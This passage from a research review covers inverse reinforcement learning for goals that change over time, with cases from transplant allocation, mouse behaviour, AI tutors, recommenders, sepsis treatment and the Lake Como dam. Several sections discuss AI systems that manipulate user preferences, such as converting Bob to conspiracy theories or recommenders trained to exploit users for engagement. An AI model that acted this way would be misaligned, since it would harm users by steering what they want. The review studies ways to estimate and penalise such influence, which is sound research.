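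Two blood measures, INR (clotting) and creatinine (kidney function), mattered least in 2000 and gained importance over the following years. The MELD score, which ranks patients by the severity of their liver disease and gives both measures heavy weight, came into use in 2002. The importance of INR and creatinine fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received exceptions to the score, and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The model had no information about these events. Bilirubin, which is also part of the score, did not gain importance until 2008.

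The timing is good evidence that the decisions changed, but describing this as a change in beliefs rather than goals is an interpretation of the model. Ashwood and colleagues placed the same kind of random-walk prior on a mouse's goal weights and called the result a changing reward. The transplant choices give no reason to prefer either description. Hüyük and colleagues note that official scores drive allocation decisions, so it is at least as plausible that doctors followed a new rule without changing their beliefs or goals.

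The Bayesian version is more restrictive than the random-walk version, which allows changes of any kind at any time. In the Bayesian version, each new observation reduces uncertainty, so beliefs move less as experience accumulates. A large reversal after years of experience would fit this model badly, which makes it possible to reject learning as an explanation.

In simulations of 500 decisions where the agent learned everything at once halfway through, the random-walk version estimated the agent's changing weights with an average error of 0.150. Fitting a single fixed reward gave an error of 0.262. Splitting the record at detected change points and fitting each piece separately gave an error of 0.294, probably because each piece had too little data. With 2,500 decisions and two larger jumps, splitting did about as well as the random walk (0.310 against 0.308).

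Hüyük and colleagues say their method does not identify anyone's real intentions. They also warn against running it first and then looking for events that explain the trends. The researcher should instead know the dates of new guidelines beforehand and test whether behaviour changed then.

### What a learner's choices can reveal

The methods above each assume a particular kind of learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can guarantee under broader assumptions. In one example, the user of a film recommender tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best.

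The learner has a fixed true reward $R^*$ and sees the reward of each action after taking it. The observer sees only the actions and, in problems with several states, the states. The observer must re-estimate the reward after every step. The results are entirely theoretical and cover two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner eventually does about as well per step as someone who had known the best action from the start:

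$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^*(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^*(a_t) \le f(T),$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. This says nothing about how the person learns or what their mistakes look like.

The other learner follows the Boltzmann rule using its current estimate $\hat R_t$ of the reward, choosing each option $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat R_t(a))$. The total error of these estimates also has to grow more slowly than $T$. This learner ends up knowing what it likes but still sometimes chooses worse options, at rates that depend on how much worse those options are.

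| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Marked as open |
| The Boltzmann choice probabilities that the true reward implies | Impossible in general | Marked as open |
| The size of each reward | Impossible in general | Possible, with an error bound |

To find the best action for a no-regret learner, the observer assumes that the learner's latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most $1+f(T)$. In the coffee example, the cheaper shop gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The person loses 10 before learning the prices, so an observer who copies last week's choice loses at most 11. This rule would also follow a change of goal one step late, so its success is not evidence that the person was learning.

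To prove impossibility, suppose someone always buys at shop A. They have no regret whether A is much better than B or the two are equally good. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate of the difference between the shops must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one case. More data never reduces this error, because a learner who has stopped trying the alternatives no longer reveals how much worse they are.

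For the Boltzmann learner with one state, the observer counts how often each action has occurred so far and takes logarithms:

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $p_t(a)$ is the share of past choices that went to action $a$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. Early mistakes stay in these shares but matter less as the record grows. For example, suppose a coffee buyer goes to B with probability 0.1 for ten weeks and 0.9 afterwards, and the true difference in value between the shops is 2.2. The difference estimated from expected shares is 0 after 20 weeks, 1.5 after 100 and 2.1 after 1,000.

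Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest error in any reward at step $t$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|A|(T-1)/\epsilon)}{t-1}} + \frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right).$$

The first term comes from estimating probabilities from a limited number of choices, and the second from the learner's own errors. The factor $\kappa_t$ is the smallest probability of any action, under either the observed shares or the true reward, so rarely chosen actions weaken the guarantee. The bound holds with probability $1-\epsilon$, but only once the learner has tried every action.

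The guarantee is useful only with a lot of data. With a 90–10 split between two options, $\beta=1$, 95% confidence and learning errors that add up to $\sqrt{t}$, the bound after 1,000 choices is about 3.3, whereas guessing that the options are equally good gives an error of 1.1. After 100,000 choices the bound falls to about 0.4. The actual error will usually be far smaller than the bound, as the coffee example suggests, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

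The entries marked as open are partly settled, because the bound for reward sizes already gives weaker guarantees for the best action and the choice probabilities. If no reward is wrong by more than $e$, the action that looks best can be at most $2e$ worse than the true best, and a similar argument limits the error in the choice probabilities. For the one-state case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a bound without the factor for rare actions.

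With several states, their method recovers the value of each action rather than its immediate reward. It also fixes the average value in each state by convention, so potential shaping remains undetermined. States the learner seldom visits contribute little to the total error. The observer also has to know $\beta$.

The theory's most important limitation for studying changing goals is that it assumes the true reward never changes. If the coffee buyer starts to care about flavour in week 500, the averaging method will blend the old and new preferences for years. The theorems show what an observer can recover when learning is the only source of change, but they don't provide a way to test whether it is.

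### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

A method can also estimate both beliefs and rewards. Inverse rational control does this for animals and people who cannot see everything that matters. It assumes that the demonstrator plans rationally given its own beliefs about the world, which may be wrong, and searches for the beliefs and rewards that together make the recorded actions most likely.

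The water port in the labyrinth, with its 90-second delay, suits this approach, because a mouse could not tell from a distance whether it had refilled. Suppose a drop is always worth 3 to the mouse, which believes that an empty port has a constant chance of refilling, after 60 seconds on average. The expected reward for a visit $t$ seconds after a drink is then

$$3\,(1-e^{-t/60}).$$

This is 0 just after the drink, 1.2 after 30 seconds and 2.3 after 90. Under a model of drifting rewards, the mouse's interest in water would appear to have fallen sharply and then recovered.

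Fitting both the value of a drop and the expected wait works only if the data can distinguish their effects. A mouse that values a drop at 6 and expects to wait 120 seconds has an expected reward of 0.48 after 10 seconds, close to the other mouse's 0.46. After 90 seconds, the values are 3.2 and 2.3. An observer who saw only quick returns could not tell whether a mouse valued the drop highly or expected a short wait.

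Rawat and Rust write that economists usually avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The researcher can then estimate those probabilities from data and only has to solve for the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating transition probabilities, implicitly make the same assumption. Under this assumption, the researcher would infer that the coffee buyer enjoyed high prices.

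Other researchers have relaxed the assumption. In cognitive science, Bayesian theory of mind treats an observed person as a planner who may hold false beliefs, and infers the beliefs and desires together. Rawat and Rust also cite work by Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak in which getting information takes mental effort. Their method recovers what people value and how hard they find it to pay attention, using only their choices. The tired shopper's choices, for example, could become less consistent because paying attention takes more effort.

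### Data that can separate them

Sometimes the researcher knows the reward and can solve for the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game. By fixing that reward and restricting the form of the beliefs, Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong could estimate how servers thought each serve direction affected their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' poor choices. If they had fixed the beliefs instead, they would have had to attribute the same serves to a goal other than winning.

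A researcher studying the coffee buyer could offer them €1 for correctly naming the cheaper shop. Because this payoff is known, the researcher can learn from the answer which shop the buyer believes is cheaper, regardless of which one they like, and then use that belief to interpret the purchases.

With a measured belief $d_t$, the choices separate into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{B})}{P(\text{A})} = w_t\,d_t + c_t.$$

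The weight $w_t$ is how much the person cares about a euro, and $c_t$ is any liking for B apart from its price. If $w$ and $c$ stay constant while $d$ moves, a changed belief is enough to explain the changed behaviour. If the choices change while $d$ stays constant, then $w$ or $c$ changed. The researcher cannot tell which from one value of $d$ in each period, and so has to vary the prices openly within each period. If tiredness only made the choices noisier, it would shrink $w$ and $c$ together.

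The timing of information also helps distinguish learning from a changed goal. If someone can learn B's price only by going there, they must visit B before learning can cause a lasting move to it. A lasting move that begins without an earlier visit or news from elsewhere would count against learning. For a better test, the researcher can randomly assign people to receive a price list in week 11 or week 16. If each group moves to B when its own list arrives, the list caused the move.

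Even then, the list may not have worked by correcting a belief. Seeing prices side by side might make people care more about price, which would raise $w$. Some people in the study will already have known both prices. If they also switch to B when they receive the list, and their measured beliefs stay the same, then the information has changed what they want.

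## Adding the influence of an AI system to the model

Unlike a price list, which reaches each person once and gives everyone the same information, an AI system replies at every turn and adapts its replies to the person. Suppose a student starts out wanting to understand a problem and ends up wanting only to hand it in. The AI's replies may have caused this change, or the AI may have detected it and adapted. The switching models described so far cannot distinguish these cases because they don't include the AI's actions.

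### A reward that the AI can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process for this kind of situation. Each value of a parameter $\theta$ picks out one reward function $R_\theta$ for the person, and the state and the parameter move together:

$$\mathcal{T}(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a_{\mathrm{AI}}).$$

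In an ordinary Markov decision process, an action changes only the state. Here the AI's action $a_{\mathrm{AI}}$ can also change $\theta$, and therefore how the person evaluates everything that follows. The parameter covers whatever affects those evaluations, including beliefs and moods, so a change in $\theta$ is not always a change of goal.

In one of their examples, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values seeing conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations, using the values he holds at each step. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher (20 against 0). Over three steps, converting him scores higher (100 against 30).

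Carroll and colleagues define an AI's policy as influencing a person's reward if the person's reward parameters would follow a different course under that policy than if the AI did nothing.

They assume that the rewards and the transition probabilities are known and ask how the AI should behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer has to estimate both. The person in their model also takes no actions, so an observer has to add a rule for how the person chooses actions, such as the Boltzmann policy.

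The switching models already have a rule for how the mode changes, but the chance of a switch depends at most on the mode, the state and the recorded history, not on what the AI did. That was enough to model a mouse in a labyrinth, because the labyrinth does not change in response to the mouse's goals.

### The extended switching probabilities

Suppose that in each turn the person acts, the AI replies, and the mode may then change before the person acts again. The extended transition kernel is

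$$\Lambda_{ij}(s,a_{\mathrm{AI}}) = P(z'=j \mid z=i,\; s,\; a_{\mathrm{AI}}),$$

where $z$ is the mode before the reply and $z'$ the mode after it. This is the part of the dynamic-reward process that moves $\theta$, with $\theta$ limited to a few values.

Most of the expectation-maximization fit stays the same:

- **Guessing the modes.** The forward-backward algorithm looks up the switching probability for the reply that the AI actually gave. The recursions do not otherwise change.
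- **Re-estimating the switches.** The procedure keeps a separate count for each kind of reply. The new $\Lambda_{ij}(s,a_{\mathrm{AI}})$ is the expected number of changes from $i$ to $j$ after that reply in that state, divided by the expected number of times the person was in mode $i$ when the AI gave it.
- **Re-estimating the rewards.** The calculation is the same, but the state has to include what the AI has put on the screen, because nobody can copy a solution that isn't there.

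The likelihood also includes a factor for the probability that the AI would give each reply. If the AI's replies depend only on things the observer has recorded, this factor is the same for every candidate set of rewards and switching probabilities, so the observer can leave it out when fitting the model. If the AI reacts to something unrecorded that is related to the person's goal, leaving the factor out can bias the result.

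A model with state-dependent switching can represent the extended kernel without new mathematics if the researcher includes the AI's latest reply in the state. The main drawback is that the model needs more data, because with two modes, 20 states and five kinds of reply, it has 200 free switching probabilities instead of 40. Nguyen and colleagues' logistic rule would need fewer parameters, since it could include the reply as one more feature.

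The researcher also needs a record of the AI's replies, because a log of only the student's clicks leaves out information the student could see. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that behavioural records often have such gaps. A doctor's sensible choice can then look like a mistake, and the inferred reward can be misleading. Their method finds the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the choices look optimal.

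### Leaving the AI's replies out

Suppose a student using an AI tutor is either in a learning mode, wanting to understand the problem, or in a finishing mode, wanting it done. A full answer moves a learning student to the finishing mode with probability 0.3, and an explanation does so with probability 0.1. The tutor gives full answers 80% of the time, at random. For simplicity, assume that students never switch back and that the researcher can see their modes.

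A model without the AI's action has one switching probability for all replies, and its best estimate is the average:

$$0.8\times 0.3 + 0.2\times 0.1 = 0.26.$$

This describes the existing tutor correctly. But the 0.26 combines the students' tendencies with the tutor's habits, so it is wrong once the share of full answers changes:

| New policy for the tutor | True chance of a switch per reply | Still learning after five replies | Prediction without the AI's action |
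|---|---|---|---|
| Always explain | 0.10 | 59% | 22% |
| Full answer 20% of the time | 0.14 | 47% | 22% |
| Full answer 80% of the time (as before) | 0.26 | 22% | 22% |
| Always give the full answer | 0.30 | 17% | 22% |

Even keeping the share at 80% is not always enough. If the tutor gave 80% of students only full answers and the rest only explanations, 25% would still be learning after five replies.

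A test on held-out conversations would barely reveal the error in a simpler model that omits the AI's action, because those conversations come from the same tutor as the training data. Adding the action improves the average log-likelihood of a switch by only about 0.02 per reply. A researcher could easily dismiss that gain, even though the simpler model overstates the switching rate under an always-explain policy by a factor of 2.6.

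### Full answers for students in a hurry

Now suppose the tutor's replies have no effect on whether students switch goals. Students in a hurry switch to finishing with probability 0.3, and the others with probability 0.1. The tutor detects phrases such as "due tonight" and gives full answers only to the students in a hurry. The researcher's data do not record who was in a hurry.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 students are in a hurry. After the first reply, 240 of the 800 who got a full answer have switched, and so have 20 of the 200 who got an explanation. The extended model therefore estimates switching probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and attributes the difference to the replies. We would expect the same counts if full answers did cause switching, so collecting more first replies from the same tutor cannot show whether they do.

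The error matters if the company acts on it and makes the tutor explain everything. The extended model predicts that first-reply switching will then fall to 0.10, but it will stay at 0.26. Adding the AI's action made the forecast worse, because the model without it would have predicted 0.26 correctly.

Recording which students were in a hurry would expose the problem but not solve it, because every student in a hurry got a full answer and the data contain no case of such a student getting an explanation. Giving the model a hidden "hurried" mode fails for the same reason.

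### Randomizing the reply

Suppose the tutor instead tosses a coin before each reply. Each kind of reply then goes to the same mixture of students, about 400 in a hurry and 100 not. The two explanations now predict different results:

| What causes the switch | Data | Switches after a full answer | Switches after an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply | Original tutor | 240 of 800 (0.30) | 20 of 200 (0.10) |
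| The hurry | Original tutor | 240 of 800 (0.30) | 20 of 200 (0.10) |
| The reply | Coin toss | 150 of 500 (0.30) | 50 of 500 (0.10) |
| The hurry | Coin toss | 130 of 500 (0.26) | 130 of 500 (0.26) |

With the coin toss, the extended model finds an effect only when there is one.

The tutor can still give full answers more often to students in a hurry, provided that every student has some chance of getting either reply and the log records that chance. Suppose it gives full answers to 90% of the students in a hurry and 10% of the others, and the replies again have no effect. Comparing the two replies directly gives switching rates of 0.29 and 0.16. If the researcher weights each case by one over the recorded probability of the reply the student got, both rates become 0.26.

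Randomizing the reply establishes that it changed what students did next, but not that it changed their reward. A student who still wants to learn might copy a full answer to save time. A later task in which everyone gets the same kind of reply is more informative. If the students who got full answers the day before still ask for solutions, they are no longer just copying an answer already on the screen, but they may have come to believe that the tutor will provide one.

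The coin toss also doesn't reveal the student's mode, which the researcher normally has to infer from a few actions. If the researcher assigns each student to the more likely mode and is right 80% of the time, a true difference of 0.20 between the replies will look like 0.12. Expectation-maximization can avoid this shrinkage by using the probability of each mode instead of assigning each student to one, as long as its model of how students act in each mode is accurate after both kinds of reply.

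### Estimating preference shifts in simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to predict, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences. In their model, the recommender shows a list of items, the user picks one, and the user's hidden internal state then changes with a probability that depends on the list. This is the extended kernel with a list in place of the tutor's reply.

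The researchers trained a neural network instead of fitting the model with expectation-maximization. They thought extending the Baum-Welch algorithm, the standard form of expectation-maximization for hidden Markov models, was promising, but it requires knowing the dimension of the hidden state. The network estimates the user's next preferences from the past lists and choices. A fixed choice rule, similar to the Boltzmann policy, turns these estimates into predicted choices, and training improves their match with the actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it interact with the trained network and tracked the estimated preferences.

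The researchers simulated all the users so that they could check the estimates against true preferences. They generated 10,000 trajectories of ten choices each under a mixture of recommenders, and used 7,500 for training. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. The simulation also made users more predictable in some parts of the circle, so moving their preferences there could help a recommender maximise long-term engagement.

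On held-out trajectories, the network predicted the next preferences about as well as exact inference with the true dynamics. It also roughly reproduced how preferences changed under a random recommender, although none of the training data came from that recommender.

A harder test was to evaluate recommenders that had learned to exploit the users. Carroll and colleagues scored the chosen items by the user's preferences at the time, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have had under a random recommender. They added up the three scores. The "penalised" recommenders were trained to maximise this total, and the others only the first score:

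| Recommender | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on the true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on the true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly rank both penalised recommenders ahead of both unpenalised ones. However, they reverse the order of the two penalised recommenders, although Carroll and colleagues write that the estimates preserve the relative ordering. They also shrink the gap between penalised and unpenalised versions to 61–66% of its true size.

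The errors made the most manipulative recommenders look better than they were. The items chosen under the two unpenalised systems scored −1.09 and −1.83 when judged by the preferences users would have had under a random recommender, but the estimated scores were 2.05 and 1.48. One likely reason is that these recommenders pushed users into situations that were rare in the training data. If so, the estimates are least reliable for the most manipulative recommenders, which most need checking.

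The simulation also avoided the problem of the students in a hurry, because its recommenders chose each list using only past lists and choices, which the network also received as input. A real platform may also use location, time of day or activity on other sites. Anyone who applied the method to a log without that information could mistake the platform's reaction to a user for an effect on the user.

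The method also depends on the choice rule. With a wrong rule, Carroll and colleagues still got fairly good estimates but predicted choices less accurately, which a researcher could notice with real users. They acknowledge, however, that different estimates of a user's preferences can imply exactly the same choices. In the simulation, restricting the form of the estimates was enough to recover good ones. Nobody can confirm that this works for real users, because their true preferences are not available for comparison.

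### When the AI changes behaviour and the goal stays put

An AI can also change people's behaviour without changing their reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that infers an expert's reward while interacting with the expert. In its example, a robot opens doors for a person walking through a maze. The person's path depends on which doors are open, but the destination stays the same. An observer who ignored the doors could mistake a detour for a change of goal.

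The method alternates between two steps. The learner first interacts with the expert and finds the expert reward that makes the observed behaviour most likely, given the learner's current estimate of its own reward. It then adjusts its estimate of its own reward so that the resulting joint policy earns more of the learner's true reward. The new policy changes how the expert behaves, so the learner collects new data and repeats both steps.

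Mao and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments. The learner's final reward was within 5% of the reward achieved by a method that knew both true rewards. In a navigation task with a robot and a simulated human, the learner scored −21.1, compared with −20.2 for the fully informed method and −101.5 for a method that ignored the mutual influence. These scores measure how well the learned policies perform, so they are only indirect evidence that the inferred reward is correct.

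Mao and colleagues let the learner affect the expert's actions, but the expert's reward never changes. In the recommender study, the system affects the user's preferences. A tutor could affect both actions and preferences at once. In a model with only one of these effects, that effect would have to account for the other's results as well.

Even when rewards are fixed, interaction between agents limits what an observer can infer. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour depends on the other agents' behaviour as well as its own reward. The paper therefore judges an inferred reward by the quality of the decisions based on it, rather than requiring it to match the true reward.

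A person's response to a system can also change while their goals stay the same. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers assistive robots whose users adapt their movements over time. A control setting that was tiring in the first hour may be comfortable in the fifth, so a user may start choosing it even though they care about effort as much as before. An observer who recorded only the chosen settings would mistake this adaptation for a change of preference. In simulations with 30 artificial users, the paper's method modelled the adaptation separately from the reward by measuring the physical outcome of each setting and learning the reward over outcomes.

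The AI can also use its influence to gather information. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) has robots steer people towards situations in which their next action reveals more about their goal. A tutor could do this by asking whether the student wants a hint or the solution. But under the extended kernel, every action can also change the mode, so offering the solution might make the student want it.

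### People who know that the system is watching

Users often know that a system is learning from them and act accordingly. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a naive user, who responds to each item according to its immediate value, with a strategic user, who also considers how the response will affect later recommendations. The strategic user's behaviour depends on what they believe about the algorithm, even if their tastes never change.

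Suppose watching a cat video is worth 1 more to someone than skipping it, but they expect it to fill their feed with cats, reducing their later reward by 2. Under the Boltzmann policy, a naive user watches with probability 0.73 and a strategic one with probability 0.27. An observer who assumes naive behaviour would infer that the strategic user dislikes cat videos. If the strategic user then opens a private window, where the choice has no later consequences, their probability of watching rises to 0.73, and an observer using a switching model would probably infer that their goal had changed.

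To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 participants in a randomized experiment. Everyone first listened as they would on an ordinary music service. Before a second session, some learned that the algorithm would give more weight to "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

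The player chose all the songs at random, so the music could not explain the difference. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who believed the study was about the general population's taste. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they acted strategically on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid seeing too much of it, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

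For inverse reinforcement learning, this means that the person's planning has to include the AI. If $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is the policy that the person believes the AI follows, the transition probabilities in the soft Q-function become

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_{a_{\mathrm{AI}}} \hat\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(a_{\mathrm{AI}}\mid s,a)\; P(s'\mid s,a,a_{\mathrm{AI}}).$$

When the AI's policy changes and the person knows it, the person is in effect moving to a new environment. According to the results of Rolland and colleagues, that could help identify a fixed reward. The change doesn't help if the new policy also changes the reward, and it can mislead the observer if the person misunderstands what the AI does.

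Strategic behaviour can sometimes make goals easier to infer. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, found that people perform a task differently when they mean to teach it, and that even standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms learn better from these demonstrations. Similarly, a student who wants good explanations may make their confusion especially clear. But one who wants a full answer might pretend to have tried the problem for an hour, and an observer would probably mistake that for the learning mode. Someone who realises halfway through that the system is learning from them may also begin to exaggerate, which could look like a switch in goals.

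### Measuring a shift and judging it

An estimate of influence needs a baseline. The tutor that gives full answers 80% of the time raises the switching rate by 0.16 compared with a tutor that always explains, but lowers it by 0.04 compared with one that always gives full answers. Carroll and colleagues used a random recommender as the baseline in their earlier study and an AI that does nothing in their later one. Neither has an obvious equivalent for a tutor, which has to respond when a student asks a question.

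Once researchers have chosen a baseline, they can estimate the size of the shift from data, but the estimate alone doesn't determine whether the shift is acceptable. The switching probabilities could be identical for a student with an exam next week and someone fixing a printer, yet the student may later regret having stopped trying to understand, while the other person may be glad to stop learning about printers.

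Carroll and colleagues illustrate this point with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values a nudge at −100. After a nudge, she has more energy and values further nudges at 100. Her rewards and transition probabilities are the same as Bob's, but many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. An observer who recovered both models perfectly could not use them to tell the two cases apart.

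"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing rewards an AI should serve, and finds that each can either encourage undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious. If the AI serves the person's initial reward, it leaves alone someone who isn't a conspiracy theorist, but it also keeps someone who already is one from changing his mind. If it serves the rewards the person would have developed without it, it gives up the chance to help them develop better ones.

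One of the stricter rules allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under each of the person's possible rewards. For both Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes, so the rule protects Bob from the conspiracy theories but also forbids the nudge.

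## Evidence from human data and a study that would test the claim

Most of the evidence so far comes from mice and simulated agents. Researchers have also fitted models with changing rewards to decisions by clinicians, robot operators, students and a dam operator, and these models usually predict choices better than models with a single reward. But people also act differently when their situation changes, even if their goal stays the same, so evidence of a changed goal has to come from people who choose differently in the same situation with the same information.

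### Stages of an illness and stages of a task

Yang, Gao and Chi (2023), in *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions*, studied how clinicians treat sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. Their method, THEMES, repeats three steps:

1. It divides each patient's record into stretches in which measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate follow a similar pattern. Moving to a different pattern carries a penalty, which shrinks if a long time has passed between measurements.
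2. It sorts the stretches by how clinicians acted in them and fits a policy to each group, using expectation-maximization.
3. It infers a reward for each pairing of a pattern with a policy, and uses these rewards to adjust the division in step 1.

The hospital records covered 52,919 visits, of which the researchers kept 195 as examples of good treatment. To choose them, they trained 100 classifiers to forecast septic shock and looked for patients who never developed it even though more than 80% of the classifiers predicted they would. This method can't distinguish a successful treatment from a mistaken forecast. The only decision in the model was whether to schedule antibiotics.

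THEMES found 11 patterns and three policies. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.905 on held-out patients, compared with 0.817 for a method that assumes a single reward. That is a large improvement, but the patterns describe the patient's condition. A clinician who always wanted every patient to survive would still treat a mild infection and severe shock differently, and THEMES would put the two in different stretches. It also fits each policy directly, so there is no separate reward function that a reader could inspect for signs of a new goal.

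Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control to move objects. With four modes, the model separated approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making minor adjustments ("idle"). Nobody had labelled these phases in advance, but they appeared consistently across different objects and surroundings.

These are stages of one task. The operator presumably wanted to move the object throughout the recording, and had to approach it before grasping it and grasp it before carrying it. The average recording visited only about eight of the 2,048 clusters of camera images that served as states, so some states may have included both an empty gripper and a loaded one. The "carry" mode could then indicate that the gripper was loaded, a detail lost when the images were grouped. With five or more modes, the extra ones captured brief gripper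 adjustments, which are even less plausible as goals.

### Sixty-five years at Lake Como

The operator of the dam on Lake Como in northern Italy is a better candidate for a change in priorities. The operator has to supply water to farms and power plants downstream, keep the lake low enough to avoid flooding the city of Como, and store water for droughts. Researchers used the daily records from 1946 to 2010 to infer how much weight the operator gave to each aim. They treated each year as one trajectory, fitted a reward to every possible run of consecutive years, and used dynamic programming to find the best division of the record into a chosen number of periods.

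With five periods, the inferred weights leaned towards flood prevention in the first two, which ran up to 1959. From 1960 to 1988, water supply had the largest weight (0.47) and flood prevention had 0.33. The weight on flood prevention was 0.94 from 1989 to 2002 and zero from 2003, when the weight was split between drought (0.59) and water supply (0.41). A record flood occurred in 1987, and severe droughts occurred in 2003, 2005 and 2006.

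Unlike grasping and carrying, these aims compete throughout, so the weights could reflect a real change in what the operator was trying to achieve. They could also reflect a change in beliefs, because an operator who cared about floods as much as before but had come to expect them more often would have kept the lake lower after 1987 too. The "operator" may also have been several people over the 65 years.

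The researchers preferred five periods partly because they fitted historical events well, so the agreement with those events is weaker support than it seems. They also found that badly chosen reward features usually produce extreme weights, with all the weight on one feature, and the weight of 0.94 on flood prevention is close to that.

### Students choosing how to use a tutor

The closest study to people using an AI assistant took place in a university probability course. In *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Capturing Evolving Student Pedagogical Strategies*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied THEMES to 221 students using an automated tutor. For each of ten problems, students chose to solve it alone, solve it with the tutor, or read a worked example. The researchers fitted the model to the 89 students who improved enough between tests or stayed in the top group,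 and used choices from earlier semesters to predict those in later ones.

The tutor and sepsis studies can be compared by how much the reward could vary:

| What the model allows | AUC, sepsis | AUC, tutor |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 0.817 | 0.801 |
| Rewards that differ between patients or students | 0.807 | 0.847 |
| Changes within one record (THEMES) | 0.905 | 0.879 |

Among patients, all of the improvement came from allowing changes within a record, as one would expect if the model was capturing changes in the illness. Among students, differences between people accounted for more of the improvement (0.046) than changes within a person (0.032).

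Even the smaller gain may not come from changing goals. The model described each student's situation with 130 features, including problem difficulty, recent accuracy and use of hints. One student stayed in the same group of situations throughout, while another moved through groups 2, 6, 1, 2, 6 and 3. Islam and colleagues interpreted the second path as a sign of shifting intentions. But a student who met harder problems or started making more mistakes could follow such a path while wanting to learn the whole time. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretation of the changing rewards is limited, and they had no separate measure of what the students wanted.

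The choice of students makes a shift even harder to find. A student who began by trying to understand and ended by trying to finish would probably have learned less, and so was more likely to be among the 132 students the researchers left out. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (Islam, Debnath and colleagues, 2026), included such students but gave less weight to those who had learned less. This weighting suits the aim of finding good ways to teach, but it reduces the influence of the cases most relevant to studying how goals shift.

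The follow-up covered 244 students over five semesters. Its new method, HALIDE, had an AUC of 0.827, compared with 0.803 for THEMES, but the scores varied by about 0.1 between semesters. The two papers describe the same rule for choosing successful students but report different numbers for spring 2021 (18 of 67 in one, 33 of 57 in the other), so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Reading goals from conversations

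As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a switching or drifting reward to people's conversations with an AI assistant. Several systems instead use language models to infer goals directly from the text.

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface that picks out a user's requests and suggestions, merges them with earlier ones and checks whether each reply addresses them. In a writing task with 20 participants, people spent less time and effort reaching their goals with this interface than with an ordinary chat window. *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (2025) describes a search assistant that compares each new query with the preceding dialogue to detect a shift in the user's goal. Both systems track what people ask for, which helps in answering them, but a request alone doesn't show whether a student who asks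 for a full solution wants to copy it or study it.

Work on simulated users usually summarises goals for a whole conversation. The user models in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) are designed to follow one high-level intent from the first message to the last. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) extracts a numbered list of goals from each conversation. In one example, the first question is whether an allergy medicine causes weight gain, and the last is how much weight a person could lose by giving up sugar. Such a list can include both interests without recording when the second one arose or whether an assistant reply prompted it.

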